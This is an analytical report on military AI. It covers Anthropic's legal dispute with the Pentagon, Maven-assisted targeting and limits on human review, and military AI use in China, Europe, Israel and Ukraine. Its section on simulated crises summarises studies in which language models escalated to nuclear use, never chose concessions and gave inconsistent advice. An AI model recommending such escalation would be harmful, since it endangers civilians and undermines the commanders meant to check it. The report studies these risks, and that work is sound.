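Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objects that the judges excused Hegseth's failure to give notice by reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed his mind. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by then.

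For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while the California ruling blocks the wider ban. Contractors can't easily tell which uses are excluded, because the purchasing rules forbid them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of" a contract. The National Law Review raises the question of whether that includes a personnel or accounting program that runs on Claude. Some companies may remove Claude altogether to be safe, which would give the narrower exclusion part of the effect of the wider ban.

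Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said its terms of service forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two that the talks failed over. He may have meant Anthropic's standing terms, which the company had offered to relax in an agreement the two sides never signed.

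### What the Pentagon obtained

The Pentagon removed Claude but did not get the terms it wanted. Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic had not publicly given up either restriction. The designation did too little financial damage to force a change. The Pentagon's contract was worth a fraction of one per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The ban on all commercial dealings might have hurt far more, but Lin suspended it within a month, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held out.

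The clearest evidence of how rivals' terms changed comes from OpenAI, whose terms did not simply loosen. The Pentagon accepted a limit in OpenAI's amended surveillance terms that was close to one of the two it had rejected from Anthropic days earlier. Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote on 2 March that the government would have a legal problem if the two companies' limits were really comparable. They also gave the government's best answer, which is that limits tied to existing law and Pentagon policy stay largely under the government's control, whereas Anthropic's did not. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

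Google had dropped its pledge not to build weapons a year before the dispute, so the designation cannot have caused that. Too few of the other suppliers' terms are public to show whether any of them made concessions. The designation may also have discouraged companies from asking for limits at all, which would be hard to detect because contracts don't show requests that were never made. Employees of leading AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened to silence professional debate about the technology's risks.

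Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon needed it less once OpenAI and others were ready to supply replacements, and an order to retrain Claude would have invited another lawsuit with an uncertain result. A government would have more reason to try compulsion if one developer were so far ahead that no rival could replace it. But the government would then also depend most heavily on that developer's engineers, and the act cannot compel them to work.

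## How military staff work passes to AI systems

The lawsuits over Claude concerned who may restrict a model. Inside a headquarters, control also depends on how much of the staff's work the model does. Staff officers gather reports, work out what they mean, compare possible actions and present a few to a commander. Software now does part of nearly every step before the commander's decision, including choosing what the commander sees.

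### One target, from sensor to signature

Suppose a drone films a lorry under some trees. An image-recognition program sorts through hours of video, picks out the lorry and labels it a probable missile launcher. Another program fuses the picture with a radio signal detected in the same wood the night before. The system then adds the lorry to a list of proposed targets, ranks it fourth, suggests a weapon and drafts the order. An officer checks the entry and the commander signs the order.

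According to press accounts of the Iran war, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System does most of this military staff work. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays the Washington Post's reporting, and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds details from the Guardian.

| Step | What Maven reportedly does | Origin of the claim |
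|---|---|---|
| Sorting and fusing | Analyses classified data from satellites, surveillance and other sources | Washington Post |
| Proposing | Produced hundreds of possible targets in Iran, with exact coordinates | Washington Post's unnamed sources |
| Ranking | Put those targets in order of importance | Washington Post's unnamed sources |
| Choosing a weapon | Recommends one, using stock levels and past results against similar targets | Guardian |
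| Checking the law | Evaluates the legal grounds for a strike | Guardian |
| Assessing the result | Analyses the effects of a strike afterwards | Washington Post |

Neither account mentions software drafting the strike orders, although an Army corps has used GenAI.mil for other operations orders. The Pentagon official who said the department's AI does not select targets by itself could still be right if "select" means giving final approval.

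The legal check is the hardest of these steps to hand over. A program can look up whether a building is on a list of hospitals, but the law of armed conflict also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A program can make that comparison only with values that somebody gave it or that it learned in training. In its review, MINT Lab found no paper that examines in detail how this law applies to AI-supported targeting.

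### What officials have confirmed

The firmest public account comes from a civil rights organisation's lawsuit over gas turbines at one of the data centres of xAI, the developer of Grok. In June 2026 the Justice Department defended xAI in the case and submitted a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, which carries a report by the AFP news agency, Stanley said that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours and that Grok was already in use within Maven.

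The headline goes further than the testimony it quotes. Stanley stated that Grok was in Maven by June and credited Maven with the strikes, but the quoted passages do not show that Grok was in Maven during those 96 hours. He also had a reason to stress the software's usefulness, because the government was arguing that cutting the data centre's power would threaten national security.

Reports of Claude's role in the Iran war rely on unnamed sources. *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Washington Post's sources said that the Maven system, with Claude built in, proposed targets before the war began. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and Anthropic and Palantir declined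 to comment. The two newspapers gave similar accounts, so Claude probably helped select targets. However, Claude was only one part of Maven, and the system's users may have credited it with work that another part did.

The evidence on Venezuela is weaker. Anews and The Business Times report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Neither cites official confirmation or describes Claude's task, which could have been anything from summarising documents to planning the raid.

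### Who makes the list

A commander who signs every order can still lose control over which orders are proposed. Suppose the software detects 400 possible targets, discards 340 as doubtful or unimportant and lists the other 60. The commander can reject any of the 60 but may never learn about the 340. If the program consistently ranks radio masts above bridges, the air force will mostly bomb radio masts, even though a human approved each attack.

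Wei and Shu argue that having a person somewhere in the process does not preserve human authority. Their design includes a log and final human approval. They also want staff to be able to reject an output without disrupting their work, and ambiguous or grave cases to go automatically to a more senior reviewer. These safeguards apply only to what the software puts forward, so a system could have all of them and still leave the commander with the same 60 targets. Staff would also need to inspect a random sample of what the software discarded.

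The commander could also set the ranking criteria in advance. An afternoon of setting criteria might give the commander more control over the campaign than an afternoon of approving entries one by one. This works only if the software applies the criteria as the commander meant them. The philosopher Karlan (2024), whose work MINT Lab summarises, warns that people who use an opaque aid can act against their own considered values while believing they are following them.

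### What models choose in simulated crises

The quality of the list depends on what a model tends to recommend. In an early test described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of countries for 14 simulated days, with 27 set actions to choose from. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Other researchers found that AI did not necessarily lead to escalation in a wargame, and *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) calls the early results mixed.

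Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and national security experts responded to the same US–China crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. According to MINT Lab, the models resembled the experts overall but differed on key actions. Developers have since replaced the models used in both 2024 experiments several times.

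*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and did not have to follow its announced intention. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower option that a rule simulating accidents raised to the highest.

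Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, and its median peak was 175 on a scale that ran to 1,000. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, with a median peak of 900. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the scenarios themselves may account for some of the change.

The game's rules also rewarded aggression. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a model that kept escalating may simply have been playing well. The models Payne tested showed something like the preference for violence that Turchin and Denkenberger predicted, but military training cannot have caused it, because these were general commercial models.

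*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a state in 151 written scenarios, with no opponent and no prize. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

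Part of the gap between Payne's 95 per cent and this 2 per cent arises because Payne counted any game with at least one nuclear strike, and a game averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would still include one. The opponent, the deadlines and the rewards for escalation probably explain much of the rest.

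For a staff officer, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the averages. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies.

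The fixed options also influenced the answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others, mostly to attach conditions or combine two options.

These experiments test a model alone, whereas a real staff includes lawyers, intelligence officers who dispute the assessment of the situation, and a commander who must answer for any deaths. Military versions of these models also have their own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the advice. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human experts the same task, so their results cannot show whether a human staff would have advised better.

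### A calculation of review time

A bad recommendation does less damage if a reviewer has time to catch it. In a hypothetical headquarters, twenty officers each review recommendations for ten hours a day, which gives them 12,000 minutes in total. If 1,000 recommendations arrive each day, the officers can spend 12 minutes on each, enough to open the images and question a colleague. If 10,000 arrive, they have 72 seconds for each. Suppose 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, and officers catch 80 per cent of the errors in 12 minutes but only 30 per cent in 72 seconds. They would then miss 4 errors a day at the lower volume and 140 at the higher one.

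| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 20 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 minutes | 200 | 140 |

The software is equally accurate in both rows, but ten times as many recommendations lead to 35 times as many mistaken approvals. The headquarters would need 200 officers to give every entry 12 minutes again. It could instead give 12 minutes to each of the 600 most doubtful entries and half a minute to each of the other 9,400. But if the software picks the 600, the officers' closest checks depend on its selection.

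US forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. This matches the first row only by coincidence, because staff had been preparing targets beforehand and press accounts do not give the number of reviewers. In MINT Lab's paraphrase, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that people with too much to review end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". None of the papers in MINT Lab's review proposes a minimum time for checking a recommendation.

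### How far people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

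The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians, 6.5 per cent of the time against 11.6 per cent. (The study's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar ratio.) Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could check the advice, civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to such errors and suggest that military education may help.

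Skill at the task could explain much of the difference, since people who already know the answer have less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 per cent, little better than chance. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and many people became used to chatbots in that time.

Cadets also differ from officers who have worked for years with a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate Maven could therefore make its reviewers less attentive. A headquarters could measure this by mixing known errors into the recommendations, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test their screeners.

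### The case for handing over the work

Speed is the best-documented benefit. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Sensors and networks improved greatly in between, so AI does not explain the whole difference. The comparison still suggests that a headquarters has changed who does which job, which the number of GenAI.mil accounts could not show. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it.

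A military with a faster staff can hit a missile launcher before it moves or fires, which may save lives on its own side. But some experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that AI would leave leaders less time to decide. Payne's results give that fear some support, because the model that was most restrained without a deadline became far more aggressive when it had one.

One case supports the argument that software makes fewer sorting errors than people. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it can apply the same test to every image. But a single case cannot show that software makes fewer errors overall. A fair comparison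 would need error rates for Maven and for a human staff working on the same images, and the accounts of the Iran war give neither. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told the Washington Post that AI "gets it wrong" and that humans need to check it when lives are at stake.

Software can also keep better records. If a log like the one Wei and Shu propose also recorded how long each review took, an investigator could see that an officer had approved a strike after 40 seconds. The log could not show whether the officer had thought about it, but a long run of 40-second approvals would be hard to reconcile with careful review.

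The claim about civilian harm is the most important and has the least evidence behind it. A system could check every proposed target against a map of schools and hospitals. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a school in the south of the country and, according to state media, killed 165 people, many of them children. Nobody had independently verified the toll when The Decoder reported it. The school appeared to be close to a barracks, and the US military said it was looking into the reports. The Decoder did not report whether software had proposed a target there, so the strike is not evidence for or against Maven.

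Greater accuracy might not reduce the total harm. If software halved the number of civilians killed per strike but led to ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die. If the armed forces instead used the extra speed to finish a fixed list of targets sooner, the number of strikes would stay the same and civilian deaths would fall by half. The outcome depends on how many targets the commander wants, and a system that can always propose additional targets makes it easier for the commander to want more.

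## Other routes: China, Europe, Israel and Ukraine

Unlike most defence ministries, the Pentagon bargains with large domestic companies that could do without its money. China's armed forces can use a Chinese developer's model without signing an agreement with the developer. Most European forces buy some of their software from the United States. Israel's intelligence units train many of the engineers who later start the country's technology companies, and Ukraine has combat data that foreign developers want.

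### China: what the state can ask of a company

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian companies and universities contribute to military strength. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence programme. Deng mainly wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi also wants the civilian economy to help the armed forces. In recent years officials have used the phrase less often in public, but their goals for the defence industry appear unchanged.

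As part of the policy, subsidies and tax incentives encourage civilian firms to adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A company that completes a small public contract may also gain access to larger, invitation-only military contracts.

Chinese law adds pressure on companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, though the government denies that it asks companies to spy abroad. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property after ordering a mobilisation, and company law obliges firms to accommodate Communist Party branches. None of these laws plainly orders developers to train military models in peacetime. No leading Chinese developer is publicly known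 to have refused a military request, so outsiders cannot tell how hard officials would press one that did. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have little chance of persuading a court to overrule the defence ministry.

### Who wins the contracts

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their purchase notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

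| Type of supplier | Organisations | Disclosed value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership make up 72 per cent of the PLA's repeat suppliers but received only about a quarter of the disclosed money. These shares of value are approximate, because more than a fifth of these companies' contracts and more than a third of those won by research institutions had no published value.

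The category "no state ownership" is also loose, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what each company reported about itself. The most successful company in this group, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It is a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and helped build state surveillance systems. A founder of Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA a complete combat drone, previously helped run a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. Such firms may be quicker and more inventive than the state arms makers, but they are not outsiders to the state as Anthropic is.

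Private suppliers were already common before the current generation of language models. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in 2021, found that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. According to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, the study used only 343 notices from April to November 2020, some of which came from state arms makers rather than the PLA. The two samples are too different to show whether the private share has grown.

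China's disclosed awards from 2023 and 2024 total $535.5 million, less than the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four agreements of July 2025. The notices exclude classified purchases, so this comparison does not show that China spends less on military AI. The number of notices rose by a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024.

Requests for bids give a better idea of what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The requests were unusually explicit about sensitive military uses, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was trying to reach commercial suppliers with no military background. One request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over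 distances of more than 200 miles.

The PLA has another reason to buy decision-support systems, which it hopes will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. This could undermine human review, since an officer is badly placed to overrule software that his superiors bought because they doubted his judgement.

### Using DeepSeek without DeepSeek

Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights, as Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*. A PLA unit can therefore download a leading Chinese model, or hire a contractor to install and adapt it, without the developer's help.

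Many Chinese military units seem to want tools based on models from DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for such tools from a six-month period. Private contractors won most of the work. One request from August 2025 was for a system to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Other units wanted DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or support psychological operations. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to NDTV's *Robot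 Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

The PLA can get both a model's weights and the right to change them, as a notice of October 2024 shows. The notice called for GLM models from another developer, Zhipu, to run on a military office network where staff could adapt them, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency's account of a US congressional report. Zhipu might not learn what staff changed or what they used the models for.

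These documents show what the PLA asked for, which may differ from what it received or used. The congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders seen by the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau's publisher, and that China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Dozens of notices is also a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. Norinco's launch is better evidence because the vehicle exists, but a manufacturer's launch does not show how much of the driving DeepSeek's model does.

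Developers' licence terms have made little difference. DeepSeek's first licence for its V3 model prohibited military use, but the company released R1 under a standard licence with no such restriction. Meta's licence for Llama 2 also prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built an intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not recall the weights.

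Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models to train their own. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. In one case, researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified work. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, a form of distillation, and ran it entirely inside military networks. Closing the researchers' OpenAI account would not have affected the model they had already trained. The Chinese government rejects US complaints about distillation and says American firms do the same.

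Some PLA specialists have doubts about the models. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 is too large for small autonomous machines, and that the more compact V3 sometimes gives unstable advice, including assigning targets too aggressively. Other researchers worry that models with public weights are easier for an enemy to study and manipulate, because the enemy can download the same model and look for inputs that confuse it.

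### How complete is fusion?

American officials often describe fusion as if every Chinese technology company were already part of the armed forces. The congressional report found that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of one company, Zhipu, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but IANS notes that the report did not explain what the visitors discussed. Civilian universities have a more direct connection through AI contracts, of which Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 in the CSET sample and Tsinghua University won seven.

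State-owned companies still receive most of the money disclosed in the purchase records, and private ones continue to face high barriers, especially in major weapons. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the policy caused private firms to enter the market. Many of the firms were founded while China's whole technology industry was growing quickly.

The suppliers' locations suggest another limit. Only five of the 331 repeat suppliers with a known headquarters are in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, are based. The sample ends just before DeepSeek became famous, so the company may have signed military contracts since. But the PLA does not seem to need a close relationship with the leading developers to use their work.

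The PLA's control of its suppliers can be uneven, as the case of Shanxi 100 Trust shows. The private firm, which uses mostly Chinese-made hardware, had won one of the largest contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. In February 2026 a notice on the PLA's procurement platform revealed a one-year ban on the company for falsified bids, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). The PLA could exclude the firm without the months of litigation that followed Hegseth's action against Anthropic, but only after giving it important work.

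China's AI companies are therefore less fused with the military in ownership and management than the slogan suggests. The PLA can still run and alter a model with public weights as freely as if it had trained the model itself, so this separation matters less for control than it might seem. But the PLA depends on commercial laboratories for future models. McFaul and Bresnick believe that these laboratories, and not the government, build China's most capable models, so the PLA needs them to keep improving their models and publishing them. If they stopped publishing, the government could order them to supply the PLA directly, but an order would not provide them with chips. In May 2025 one PLA laboratory requested 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to work with DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick use such requests to argue for stricter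 export controls, though they accept that they cannot tell from the documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

### Europe: Palantir for NATO and Britain

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025. The alliance's military headquarters said the purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, one of the fastest in NATO's history. The system serves Allied Command Operations, which would direct a NATO campaign. National forces can use other systems, but those that want to exchange data easily with the headquarters have a reason to choose software compatible with Maven.

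An alliance of 32 countries benefits from speed and a common picture of the battlefield, but all of them would be affected if one American supplier failed or withdrew. NATO can end the contract, and Palantir can decline to renew it. The US government could probably also interfere through its export controls on military technology. European officials used to consider that a remote possibility, but it became easier to imagine after Washington suspended intelligence support for Ukraine the same month NATO signed the contract.

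Wei and Shu think that allies need compatible rules and records but not identical models, so that each country can choose its own supplier. They also propose that military buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. A NATO headquarters could find out by switching Maven off for a day during an exercise.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a longer relationship with Palantir. It signed a three-year agreement worth £75 million in 2022. In September 2025 the government announced a strategic partnership, under which Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and make the country its European headquarters for defence. At the end of that year the ministry awarded Palantir another three-year contract without a competition, this time worth about £240 million, which roughly tripled the annual value from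 £25 million to £80 million.

The ministry says that its data remain under its own control. That answers the worry that Palantir might misuse or sell them, but the ministry might still be unable to leave if it needs Palantir's software to find the connections between its records. When the 2022 agreement ended, the ministry gave Palantir a larger one without inviting rivals to bid. This may mean that the product was good, but it could also mean that the ministry had come to depend on it.

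The Swiss army considered the same question and was more cautious. In an internal assessment, which the magazine *Republik* published in December 2025, it warned that the US government might gain access to data held in Palantir's systems and that the army might come to rely on the company's specialists. Palantir disputed the magazine's account. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, can require American companies to hand over data in their possession even when it is stored abroad. The law's effect depends on whether the company can reach the data, so a system that runs on a ministry's own disconnected machines carries much less of this risk.

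### France: does a home-grown supplier change who has control?

France has tried to build more of the system itself. In 2024 the armed forces ministry created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, with a budget of about €300 million a year. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, is a military engineer who previously worked at Google. The agency develops AI for the services and oversees a supercomputer for classified work, which is not connected to the internet.

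In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company and Europe's best-known developer of large language models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several associated public bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, manages the agreement. The ministry said the models would run on French-controlled infrastructure.

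This gives France more control than Britain has in two of the four respects. The ministry's organisation can run the model from day to day, and Mistral cannot switch off a copy on a disconnected military machine. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could keep using those models even if the company changed owners or fell out with the government. A French court would hear any legal dispute.

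The ministry still depends on Mistral for better models. Choosing a national supplier can leave fewer alternatives. France has no second developer of the same standing, whereas the Pentagon could replace Claude with models from several American companies. France could keep a foreign open-weight model in reserve, but this would weaken the political case for buying French.

The hardware is also foreign. The ministry ordered its classified supercomputer from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecommunications company Orange, after the French manufacturer Atos lost the competition. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, and its shareholders include American investment funds and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. A US export restriction could not stop the machines France already has, but it could make them hard to replace. France's domestic intelligence service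 renewed its contract with Palantir in December 2025, nearly ten years after first hiring the company. Many French officials had hoped the arrangement would be temporary.

A domestic supplier therefore changes which government can pressure the developer more than it changes what the developer can do. A ministry gains control mostly by running the model on its own machines, which a British or Dutch ministry could also do with Mistral's open-weight models.

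### Israel: the unit and the industry

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence. It selects some of the country's most able conscripts at about 18, trains them in programming and data analysis, and releases most of them a few years later. Many then found or join technology companies. Veterans helped found the security firms Check Point and Wiz, and Google agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz for $32 billion. Former soldiers also bring their commercial experience back to the military when they return for reserve duty.

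Through conscription, Israel exchanges people between its military and technology companies on a much larger scale than the United States, where the Army had to commission executives before they could advise it in uniform. In March 2025 the *Guardian* and the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that Unit 8200 had built a language model from a huge collection of intercepted Arabic conversations, with help from reservists who worked at large technology companies. If the report is right, this was a full merger, in which a single military organisation collected the data, trained the model and planned to use it, though on a smaller scale than the training of a frontier model.

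Israel's best-known military AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, are decision-support tools that help choose targets. Probasco and colleagues cite both, along with Maven, as examples of such tools. According to *+972*, which spoke to six unnamed intelligence officers in 2024, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and Gospel recommended buildings as targets. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. They also said that some of them spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack.

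At that rate, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate were the same across the list, around 3,700 of those people would not have been militants. The review would have been unlikely to find them, because the officers said they mainly used the 20 seconds to confirm the target was a man.

The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and says that analysts must verify each target independently. In both accounts, software supplied information and a person gave approval, but the accounts differ on how much the person did. The military has not published any review logs that might settle this. There is also little independent research. MINT Lab describes a 2024 paper by Kozlovski and Atay on the reported systems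 as one of the few works in its collection to document AI targeting in a real war.

### Microsoft withdraws a service

Israel built its targeting systems itself but stored some of its intelligence data with foreign companies. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, much of it in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

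Smith said the investigators had not read the customer's data, because Microsoft's privacy commitments did not allow it. They used the company's own records instead, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These supported parts of the press reports, such as the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft's earlier review, announced in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company therefore had the power to enforce its rules all along but did not discover the problem itself.

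The withdrawal came 50 days after the first report. The *Guardian*'s sources said the unit had moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision had done no operational damage. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work.

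This is the clearest public example of a foreign supplier enforcing its terms against a military customer. Microsoft could do it because the service ran on its own servers. Anthropic had no such power over a copy of Claude on a US classified network. Microsoft forced the unit to move its data elsewhere but did not end the surveillance. The unit could move because storage is much easier to replace than a frontier model that staff have built into their work.

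Israel had prepared for this risk in another contract. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Nimbus, an Israeli government cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that the contract bars both companies from suspending service because of how Israel uses it, even if that use breaks their ordinary rules. This resembles an "any lawful use" clause, but the customer is a foreign government and much smaller than the Pentagon. A small state can obtain such terms if it asks for them before signing and more than one company wants the contract.

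### Ukraine: data as a bargaining asset

Ukraine can't match the United States or China in money or computing power, but its forces have recorded a large amount of drone footage since 2022. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours by the end of 2024, its founder told Reuters. Developers need this footage because a model trained on clean photographs of tanks may fail to recognise one that is under a net, in smoke or half destroyed.

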